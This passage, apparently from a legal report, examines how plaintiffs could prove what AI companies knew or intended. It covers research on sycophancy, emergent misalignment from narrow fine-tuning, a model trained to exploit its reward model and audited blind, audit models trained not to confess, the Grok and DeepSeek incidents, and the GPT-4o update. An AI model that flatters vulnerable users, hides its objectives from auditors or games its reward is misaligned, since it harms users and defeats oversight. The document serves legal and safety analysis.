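### Why a documented side effect is foreseeable

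Yao and colleagues trace the published evidence back to 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large models tended to agree with users' stated opinions. By 2024, other researchers had reported that chat models abandoned correct answers 10–80% of the time when a user objected, depending on the model and the wording. Developers had therefore had more than two years of warnings when OpenAI released its faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025. Although a company could still say it hadn't expected its own model to get worse, it could hardly claim the risk was unknown.

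However, a company that could foresee flattery may not have been able to foresee a death. The legal test is whether a reasonable company could have anticipated this kind of harm, and much of the early research was about models giving wrong answers to quiz questions and echoing users' political opinions. The studies cited by Shapira and colleagues on models reinforcing delusions date from 2025. A family whose relative died in 2023 would therefore have a weaker argument from the research than one whose relative died in 2026, unless the company's own tests had shown the danger earlier.

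A remedy was also available. In 2024, Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman showed that subtracting points for agreement reduced sycophancy, and Shapira's team has since derived the smallest such penalty that would stop training from increasing it. A plaintiff could call this a precaution that Larkin failed to take. Larkin's experts would reply that the penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because users often only imply their beliefs and a neutral reply can look like a mild endorsement.

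### When a narrow lesson spreads

Flattery is related to the approval that produced it, but training can also cause bad behaviour unrelated to its examples. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour caused by narrow fine-tuning.

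*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. When the researchers trained a model on the same code presented as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that the code's apparent purpose mattered more than the code itself.

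Nadaf's own experiments suggest why the lesson spreads. In a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he found a pattern of internal activity that corresponded to a reckless speaker and was already present before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern throughout that fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Blocking it wasn't a usable fix, because the model then failed to learn the narrow task as well. The course-material result also did not replicate in this smaller model, where versions trained on the "educational" code misbehaved at least as often as those trained on the plain insecure code.

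The latest follow-up shows how much depends on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and tested them on eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions from the dataset's own subject. They measured the change as a share of the room left for it:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

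A model that went from misbehaving 20% of the time to 60% would score 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.001 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. Models fine-tuned on harmless answers to the same prompts barely changed. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also got worse at ordinary tests. The fine-tuning method may have applied to too little of Qwen's unusual architecture to affect the model much.

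Fine-tuning on insecure code, which started this line of research, produced an average score of zero on Betley's eight questions across these models. Yet it increased discrimination, which those questions did not detect. A company that ran only this standard short test could have concluded that its fine-tuning was safe.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This doesn't yet give developers a dependable warning. But since early 2025 a company has been able to foresee that narrow fine-tuning might damage unrelated behaviour, even if it can't say which. Negligence then depends mostly on whether the company tested the model broadly enough after each round of fine-tuning. Before 2025, it would have had a strong argument that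 the damage was unforeseeable.

Hilbert argues that when a model develops an unexpected behaviour in pursuit of a goal that people gave it, those people bear more responsibility for having chosen that goal. The argument fits sycophancy, because flattery helps a model win approval. It fits emergent misalignment poorly, because arguing for human extinction doesn't help a model write insecure code.

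### Three Grok incidents

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to Gizmodo, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change broke company policy, but that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

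The replies started suddenly and had nothing to do with the questions, which fits a prompt change. Neowin reports that Grok's replies also claimed it had been told to address the subject, but chatbots' explanations of their own behaviour are often made up. By xAI's own account, someone instructed Grok to behave this way, so the open question is whether that instruction counts as the company's. An employee can break a rule and still be acting in the course of their work, so calling the change "unauthorised" doesn't by itself protect xAI from liability. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. Under Bant's theory of systems intentionality, a second failure of the same safeguard makes it harder to call the result a mistake.

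In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said an update late on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Staff looked for the cause through ablations, changing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour continued. The programmer Simon Willison reprinted their findings on his blog, attributing the statement to Grok's own account on X (Willison, 2025). Staff blamed three instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post, and the third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI said these lines together led Grok to set aside its core values and reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

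That account leaves out a deliberate change by xAI. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the preceding holiday weekend the company had changed Grok's public instructions to allow "politically incorrect" claims. According to The Decoder, the new prompt after the incident still included instructions to avoid simply echoing consensus views and to assume that the media were biased. So xAI asked for the provocative tone, but there is no evidence that it asked for the antisemitism. Staff may have accepted the risk in order to make the chatbot engaging, or they may not have foreseen it. An investigator should ask why xAI had retired the old instructions. If someone had dropped them because they produced replies like these, the company already knew that they could cause this behaviour.

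The third incident came within days. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on a contentious subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. Willison (2025, *Grok*) reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and it looked up Musk's views and replied "Israel". Another user saw it search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine".

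Willison found nothing about Musk in the system prompt, which instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a long comparison of both positions. The Decoder reported that Grok didn't look up Musk's views on harmless questions such as the best type of mango. Willison's best guess was that Grok treated Musk's opinions as its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. He thought there was a good chance nobody had intended this.

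xAI soon gave much the same explanation and added a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. Of the three incidents, this one gives the best support for an unforeseen origin, because an outsider had reached that explanation before xAI offered it. It isn't conclusive, since the prompt can't rule out that xAI had rewarded agreement with Musk during training. The version history also shows that fixing such a problem can take more than one attempt. For a related fault, in which Grok had picked up the surname "MechaHitler" from a meme, xAI told it not to search for its own identity and later added the words "even when asked", as Willison (2025) notes.

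### DeepSeek's insecure code

In November 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company. Its researchers gave the model coding tasks and added details that had no bearing on the code. Without such details, about 19% of the model's code had serious security flaws. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. The model also refused about 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, sometimes after planning a full answer in its visible reasoning.

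CrowdStrike ran the model on its own machines, so DeepSeek could not have altered the replies as they went out. The refusals look deliberate, because Chinese rules require chatbots to follow official political values and DeepSeek presumably trained its model to comply. The insecure code is harder to explain. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to sabotage particular groups, and suggested that political training had caused emergent misalignment. The model would have learned to associate certain words with something bad, and that association would have spread to its code. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have offered a public explanation.

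The behaviour was most plausibly an unforeseen side effect, but CrowdStrike's results don't establish this. They show that the wording of the prompt changed the code, and would look much the same if somebody had trained the model to write worse code for Tibetans. DeepSeek has had notice of the problem since the results were published. If it kept the same behaviour in a later model without investigating, a plaintiff could argue that it had left a known fault unfixed.

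### Telling the origins apart

The prompt's version history is the natural place to start because it can show who changed which words and when. In the May incident, it could establish who gave the instruction. It can't show what the author expected the words to do, or anything about behaviour that came from training. A published prompt is less useful than the company's internal history, because old code can insert instructions that the public version lacks, as xAI says happened in July.

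Investigators can then rerun the model with one component changed. For Larkin, they might replay the conversation without the memory feature, then with an older prompt. They would need the exact model, settings and stored memories, and many repetitions, because the same prompt can produce different replies. A clear difference shows that the component contributed to the behaviour, but not that anyone at Larkin had run the comparison before or would have understood the result.

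If removing the prompt and memory makes no difference, the cause probably lies in training. Comparing saved copies of the model from each stage can narrow it down, as Yang's team did, but a company may not have kept them. A single stage also combines many decisions about data, rewards and settings, and the conflicting results on OLMo 3 show that two competent experts could point a jury to different stages.

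A seemingly more direct approach is to search the training data. Yang and colleagues scored samples of data by how strongly each activated a pattern inside the model that corresponded to sycophancy. The four highest-scoring datasets in each model family all consisted of example responses. These scores can help narrow the search, but they don't prove that the data caused the behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data* reports that removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples from the preference data had little effect on sycophancy, although the same method worked for other behaviours. Finding no flattering examples would therefore be good evidence that nobody had asked for flattery through the data, but it wouldn't rule out the data as a cause.

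A blind audit tests whether investigators can find a model's objective without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, including by exploiting the reward model's supposed flaws. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it made no sense, because it had learned that reward models scored this highly. Four teams then investigated the model. The three with access to its internals and training data identified the objective, one of them in about 90 minutes. The fourth could only chat with the model, and failed. A family without legal discovery has much the same limited access as the fourth team.

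Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, and found audits harder when a model had been trained not to confess. An audit that finds no planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence that there was none, especially if the company had a reason to hide it.

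Even a successful audit can only show what the model learned. Marks's team planted the objective deliberately, but a developer with a faulty reward model could produce a similar one by accident, and auditors might find the same patterns inside both models. The researchers could tell the audit teams whether the objective was deliberate, but in a lawsuit the family would have to find out from the people who chose the reward, or from what they wrote at the time.

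## Internal policies, messages and launch decisions as evidence

Before anyone sues over a product, people at a technology company write a lot about it in draft policies, warnings to colleagues, chat jokes and requests for launch approval. Suppose the family's lawyers obtain two documents from Larkin. In one, a chat message, an engineer tells a friend that the product is "basically emotional blackmail". In the other, a signed launch plan, the head of product accepts more conversations about self-harm in return for a 4% rise in daily use. The launch plan is less sensational but much stronger evidence, because it shows that the person who made the decision had been told of the danger when she made it.

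### Five questions to ask of a document

| Question | Stronger evidence of intent or recklessness | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | Someone who made the decision or advised on it | Someone with no part in the decision |
| Who approved it? | A senior person who had read the relevant passage | Nobody, or someone who signed a long document unread |
| How specific is it about the harm? | It identifies the injury, the people at risk and the cause | It expresses a general worry |
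| When did they write it? | Before the release, or before a decision to continue | After the injury |
| What happened next? | The company went ahead unchanged, or hid the finding | The company investigated or fixed the problem |

How much an internal document proves depends on several factors together, including how precise its warning was, who read it and what they did next. A precise warning that never reached a decision-maker suggests negligence in how the company handled warnings. If the head of product read the warning and launched anyway, a plaintiff can argue recklessness. Company documents very rarely prove an intention to injure, but they can prove that someone wanted the model to behave as it did.

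The author's position in the company can also determine whether a jury sees a document. In federal court, a plaintiff can generally use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerned the employee's job. California's narrower rule usually requires the employee to be senior enough to speak for the company. A California judge may still admit a junior employee's warning to show that the company received it, but not to show that the warning was true.

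Courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, since that would discourage repairs. Evidence of how a company responded therefore helps a plaintiff most when the company did nothing. California makes an exception to this rule for strict liability claims, where plaintiffs can use later repairs as evidence.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, which was more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots (Willison, 2025). One passage read, "It is acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children*, the standards also permitted a chatbot to call a child's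 body "a work of art". Other passages allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, Global News reports. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. In a statement to Reuters, reprinted by PC Gamer, a spokesperson said that these examples and notes "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that those policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors.

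This document is unusually strong evidence on the first three questions. The people building the product wrote it, three departments approved it, and it described the behaviour in detail, with sample replies. Reuters also reported that the rules forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Someone had evidently thought about where to draw the line, which makes it harder to believe that the passages were a mistake.

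Meta's explanation is still possible. A lawyer who approves 200 pages may not have read every example, and somebody could have added a note after the approval. The version history would settle this. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Senator Hawley (2025) asked for every draft, redline and final version, and said he intended to learn who had approved the rules and how long they had applied. Senator Edward Markey called the inclusion of the passages "inexplicable" and pointed out that the document repeatedly gave examples of conversations with children.

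The replies that the document listed as acceptable were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so it shows that Meta permitted its chatbots to flirt with children, not that Meta wanted them to. That permission can still affect training, because contractors who compare replies to a child would have no reason to mark down a flirtatious one.

A plaintiff would therefore have good evidence that Meta's staff accepted romantic replies to children, but much less about injury, because the published passages don't discuss what such conversations might do to a child. Meta might say that nobody had considered the effects, but that would be hard to argue when its chief ethicist was among the approvers.

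Later court filings concern more senior people. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta messages from early 2024 that New Mexico had obtained in discovery. According to the state's filing, child-safety staff had objected to AI companions designed for romantic role-play. One employee wrote that colleagues had pushed for a control to let parents switch off the chatbots, but the product's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta replied that the state had cherry-picked the messages, and that they showed Zuckerberg directing that sexually explicit companions not be available to younger users.

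The staff who objected were responsible for child safety, and they warned of a specific danger while the company was still deciding. The evidence about Zuckerberg is weaker because the employee was passing on what others had said he decided. His own messages or testimony would be stronger evidence. Meta's reply is only a partial defence. If Zuckerberg told staff to keep explicit companions away from younger users, he did not want those users to have explicit conversations, but he knew the risk existed.

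### What the Los Angeles jury decided

No jury has yet ruled on documents about a chatbot's behaviour, but juries have seen similar documents about social media, most prominently in *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*, the first test trial in the Los Angeles litigation. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said that using the platforms as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial. Because Judge Kuhl had already dismissed the strict liability claims, the jury had to judge the companies' conduct.

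At the start of the trial, the Associated Press reported that her lawyers had shown jurors messages in which one Meta employee compared Instagram to a drug and called staff "basically pushers". NPR reported on another Meta document, which stated that to "win big with teens" the company had to "bring them in as tweens". The message about pushers is vivid, but it fails most of the five questions because it was banter, nobody approved it, and it didn't identify an injury. The document about tweens is more valuable because it concerned strategy. It suggests that people at Meta wanted users below Instagram's minimum age of 13, though not that they wanted to hurt them.

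The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours across nine days, according to Fortune (2026). On 25 March it found both companies negligent and found that they had failed to warn of the danger. Ten jurors supported the plaintiff on every one of these questions and two opposed her, as Good Morning America reports. (A California civil verdict needs nine of twelve.)

The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube included a question on whether the company knew, or should reasonably have known, of the danger to minors.

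A juror could answer yes while believing that nobody at YouTube had noticed anything, so this part of the verdict doesn't establish what either company knew.

The jury separately found that both companies had acted with malice, a finding that depended on their state of mind. Conscious disregard is enough for malice in California, so jurors could reach that finding without believing that Meta or YouTube had set out to harm the plaintiff. The verdict doesn't show which documents persuaded them.

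The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70% of it and YouTube for 30%. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to the Daily Journal. Meta's share of the $6 million total was $4.2 million. Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal and that the case "misunderstands YouTube", as Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports. A Los Angeles judge has since refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

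### New Mexico's child-safety case

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that it had misled the public about children's safety and created a public nuisance. The state's lawyers compared Meta's public assurances with internal research that the company had mostly kept secret, according to MLex. This approach needs only a document showing what staff had found and a public statement that doesn't match it.

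On 24 March 2026, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. It set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in all. The state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on an estimate of 208,700 teenage users and two violations for each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial*.

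The legal question before the jury was narrower than whether Meta "knowingly harmed children's mental health", which is how PBS described the finding. The judge told jurors to count young people who had used the platforms because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks. The Act covers false or misleading statements that a company makes "knowingly", and New Mexico's Supreme Court has held that this includes statements the company should have known were misleading. Civil penalties require the deception to be wilful, but not the injury.

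Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury. The state asked for $3.7 billion, according to Salvatore's *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* (2026). On 6 August the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for treatment and prevention, which brought the total to $942 million. His ruling, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), cites several internal documents by date.

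| Document | What Meta's staff recorded | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Report, 2018 | Autoplay, endless scroll and some notifications were "addictive-like" | Early knowledge of a danger in named features |
| Test results, June 2019 | 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers | Very specific about both the danger and the victims |
| "Teen Fundamentals" presentation, May 2020 | Teenagers' brains made them "very vulnerable" to novelty and reward; notifications and likes kept them coming back | Knowledge of the weakness and of the features that acted on it |
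| Chat message, October 2020 | A feature that suggests contacts caused 80% of prohibited connections between adults and minors | Specific, but one employee's figure |
| "Late Night Use" presentation, August 2022 | 18.3% of teenage Instagram users showed signs of problematic use in a week | Knowledge of how common the problem was |

"Teen Fundamentals" is particularly useful to a plaintiff because it described both the danger and the features that added to it in one presentation, whereas the family would have to combine what two teams knew at Larkin. It was a research document, though, and the judgment doesn't identify who read it or what they decided afterwards.

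The two documents about adults contacting minors are stronger evidence together because they are 16 months apart and both concern harmful recommendations. They suggest that a known problem lasted for more than a year, unless Meta can show that they describe different faults.

Biedscheid found that Meta had "knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers. Knowledge mattered to his ruling because New Mexico's nuisance statute requires it. He also upheld the common-law nuisance claim, which does not require it. By the definitions used earlier, the finding is closer to recklessness than to an intention to injure, because he found that Meta intended the engagement and knew that some teenagers would suffer for it. The finding rested partly on an expert witness's testimony about what Meta had known. Many American courts restrict such testimony, so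 Meta could raise this on appeal.

The judge accepted that Meta's platforms had real value, that other companies shared the blame and that Meta had significantly improved its protections during the case. He cut the state's proposed 15-year plan to five years and refused to order changes to the recommendation algorithm. Meta told Fox Business that it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal (*New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M*).

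### An instruction from the chief executive

A second New Mexico case, about privacy on Facebook, produced evidence that comes closer to proving purpose. In September 2026 a jury found about 43.9 million wilful violations of the same Act. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that in October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. He relied on 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years, and found that Facebook kept making its promises after employees warned that it couldn't keep them.

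His order quotes a private email from Zuckerberg about a change to users' privacy settings: "Give them a chance to change their privacy settings but obviously don't encourage it." Zuckerberg was the chief executive, and he was giving an instruction about a rollout and specifying the result he wanted, so there is no need to infer his purpose from anyone else's notes. But the email proves his purpose only about the settings, not that he wanted outsiders to misuse people's data.

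Meta argued that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw, relied on or was harmed by the statements. It asked for a penalty of no more than about $3.4 billion, while the state wanted $35 billion to $40 billion, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). An appeal is likely.

### The settlement with the other states

Most states' claims against Meta never reached a verdict. A trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026 over claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey that Meta had knowingly designed features that encouraged compulsive use, as Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports. Meta settled eight days later.

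Meta's main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if its competitors accept similar terms. A separate deal with Texas brings the total to roughly $18 billion. Meta also agreed to limit teenagers' daily use and block overnight access unless a parent lifts the restrictions. The terms still needed court approval when the California Attorney General's office announced them in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

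Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement is not a finding about what it knew or wanted. The timing still leaves room for speculation, because a day earlier lawyers had questioned the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teenagers' safety, according to Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*. If staff kept the data from him so that he wouldn't know about a danger, plaintiffs could argue wilful blindness. But staff may have had an ordinary reason, such as protecting users' privacy, and the trial ended before the jury could decide.

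Future plaintiffs may not learn much from Meta's settlement with the states. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal documents and communications, but the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Individuals and school districts can continue their own cases.

### How companies defend their documents

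A company's lawyers usually object first that the plaintiff has quoted selectively. The objection is often fair, since a plaintiff may show the jury ten sentences from millions of pages. The company can then put the rest of the document in evidence. If the next paragraph of Larkin's launch plan had committed the company to a new crisis filter, the plan would look very different. The objection is less convincing when the company has the full record and doesn't produce the missing context.

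Companies also present dissent as a sign of a healthy process. They argue that staff who feel free to write down their objections make a product safer, and that they will stop if every objection can be used as evidence in court. This is a serious argument for leaving room for disagreement, but it doesn't excuse ignoring it. A healthy process also leaves a written answer to the warning, and a company that can produce one has a good defence even if the answer turned out to be wrong. In the privacy case, Mathew found that the promises had continued despite the warnings.

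A draft that nobody adopted is poor evidence of what a company wanted. If an employee at Larkin proposed rewarding emotional dependence and the head of product refused, the refusal would help Larkin. But investigators should still compare the draft with the product, because a company can reject a proposal and later do much the same thing under another name. Meta can't argue that its chatbot standards were an unadopted draft if, as Reuters reported, three departments had approved them.

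Hindsight may be the hardest problem for a jury to overcome. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those who judged before any flood thought one too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who knew that a flood had followed said the city was negligent not to take the precaution.

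Suppose Larkin's staff recorded 300 concerns before a launch and ten turned out to be justified, including one that described a later death. The family's lawyers would find that entry, and it would look like a prediction to a jury. But if all the concerns looked alike before the launch, the head of product had reason to give each only about a 3% chance of being right. That doesn't excuse her for ignoring the warning, because if each concern took two hours to check, Larkin could have checked all 300 in 600 hours, which is a small burden compared with a death. A specific warning also deserves more attention than a vague one because it is easier to test.

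### What carries over to chatbots

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 have borrowed much of the case against Meta. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they contrast OpenAI's public claims of safety with whistleblowers' warnings and treat sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to increase engagement and build dependency. The New Mexico Department of Justice said it built its case against Meta on "design choices and deceptive statements, not user content". That approach suits chatbots well because the company's own model produces the words.

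In a brief passage on Meta's chatbots, Biedscheid's judgment also noted that Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers evade its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they didn't use its chatbots as instructed. He held that such misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected", and ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised conversations between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. A company that has studied how teenagers behave on one of its products will struggle to claim that it didn't expect the same behaviour on another.

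Evidence about engagement goals is harder to apply to chatbots. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified for New Mexico, explained that a recommendation algorithm ranks posts according to goals its developers set. A document that sets engagement as the goal is thus fairly direct evidence of why the algorithm showed a teenager one post after another. A similar document from a chatbot company would be less direct evidence of why the chatbot responded as it did. Training for longer conversations might produce flattery, appeals to stay or just longer answers, and the staff who chose the goal may not have known which to expect.

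Chatbot companies write some documents that social media companies had less need for, because a chatbot company must decide what its model may say. Meta's standards included sample replies to children, so they relate much more directly to a harmful conversation than a presentation about notifications could. OpenAI's changes to its Model Spec have become evidence in the ChatGPT suicide cases for a similar reason.

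The dates of internal documents will cause more difficulty in cases against chatbot companies. Meta's documents described features that stayed in place for years, so a warning from 2018 could still be relevant in 2023. A chatbot company may replace its model several times a year, and a fault in one version may be absent from the next. The company will say that an old warning concerned a different product. The plaintiff then needs to show that the fault was still present in the version the injured person used, usually with test results for that version.

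## Test results and monitoring logs as evidence of what a company knew

A stored test result usually includes the date and model version, so a lawyer can tie it to the chatbot the injured person used. The score alone is weak evidence of the company's state of mind, so the lawyer also has to find out whether anyone tested for the relevant risk, what score the company considered acceptable, who could have stopped the release, and what they did when they saw the result.

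Suppose Larkin ran 400 simulated conversations with suicidal users, and the model replied dangerously in 14 of them, or 3.5%, when Larkin's own limit was 2%. If the head of product saw this and launched anyway, the family could argue recklessness. If somebody had raised the limit to 4% the day before, the final report would show a pass, and the family would need an earlier draft to discover the change. If Larkin had never set a limit, its lawyers might call 3.5% normal for a difficult test, but they would struggle to explain how anyone had decided the model was safe enough.

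A perfect score can also mislead. About one in 10,000 of Larkin's real conversations with distressed users goes badly, so a test of 400 typical conversations would have a 96% chance of finding no bad ones. Larkin would need to test about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Companies test models on hard cases because these reveal faults faster, but the results exaggerate how often users meet those faults. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. A plaintiff can't fairly tell a jury that the older model failed 23% of suicidal users, because OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong. If OpenAI first ran the test after releasing the older model, the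 77% is also no evidence of what anyone knew at that launch. The scores themselves are open to dispute because OpenAI marked the test automatically. Human marking would be disputable too, because clinicians in a separate review of the models' replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a GPT-4o update that combined several changes, including a new reward for thumbs-up clicks, better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI later concluded that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The sycophancy went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began restoring the old version on 28 April.

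| What an investigator would ask | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Did anyone test for sycophancy? | No launch test measured it. Researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process |
| What did the other checks find? | Good automated scores, approval from trial users, and unease among some expert testers, who were more concerned about tone and style |
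| What limit applied? | None for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it |
| Who could block the release? | Certain safety tests could. Problems with the model's general behaviour were not formal grounds for stopping it, and OpenAI doesn't name the people who decided |
| What did they decide? | To launch, because trial users liked the model |

The argument for negligence is strong. OpenAI had a written policy against the behaviour, staff had discussed the risk, and outside researchers had been measuring it since 2022. A sycophancy test would have been a small burden compared with the possible harm to users, who numbered 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice hadn't been a primary focus. It offered this as a lesson learned, but a plaintiff could call it a failure to notice how people were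 using the product.

OpenAI's lawyers would reply that the company ran several kinds of checks, that the results were good, and that the missing test looks obvious only in hindsight. The quick withdrawal also helps their case, but mostly on how OpenAI acted after it noticed the problem.

To argue recklessness, a plaintiff would start with the staff's earlier discussions about sycophancy in GPT-4o. OpenAI also described the launch as a deliberate choice, saying that staff weighed the testers' doubts against the good scores and relied on the scores. The plaintiff would argue that people at the company knew of a danger, received a new warning and released the model because users liked it.

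The weakness of this argument is that the warning was vague. Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and nobody flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Someone who knows that a chatbot flatters people doesn't necessarily know that it may injure them. On OpenAI's account alone, a jury could easily find the company negligent but could only guess at whether it was reckless. The plaintiff would have a much better case for punitive damages if the minutes of those earlier discussions mention users in a mental health crisis and the person who approved the launch had read them.

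Plaintiffs also have to match a company's account of a model to the version they used. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his delusions before he attempted suicide in March 2025. His complaint quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o had "skewed" towards "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies. That statement described the April update, which came out weeks after the attempt and so can't have caused it. The update could still matter to his claim that later chats slowed his recovery. The earlier discussions are more useful to him because they seem to have concerned GPT-4o in general. They also mean that restoring the previous version didn't show that version was safe.

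### What a figure about all users proves about one

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that this is 1.2 million people a week, based on more than 800 million users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but the groups overlap, so the two figures can't be added together.

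For any injury after that date, the figures make it very hard for OpenAI to say it couldn't have foreseen that suicidal people would use ChatGPT. For earlier injuries, the family needs to know when staff first made the estimate, because companies often have such numbers for months before publishing them.

OpenAI's figures don't show how often ChatGPT made things worse. Some people in a group of 1.2 million users will attempt suicide whatever a chatbot tells them. OpenAI said its update had cut the rate of replies about suicide that fell short of its standards by 65%, but it did not publish the rate itself. It could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. If each of the 1.2 million users had one relevant conversation a week, the first would mean 120,000 substandard conversations a week before the update, and the second 1,200. A plaintiff should ask for the actual rate in discovery.

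Nor does a population estimate establish that the company knew about a particular user. Staff can produce it from a sample of conversations without identifying anyone. Even where a system does flag individuals, many of the flags will be wrong, as OpenAI explained by comparing its problem to screening for a rare disease. The arithmetic is:

chance that a flagged user is at risk = users flagged correctly ÷ all users flagged

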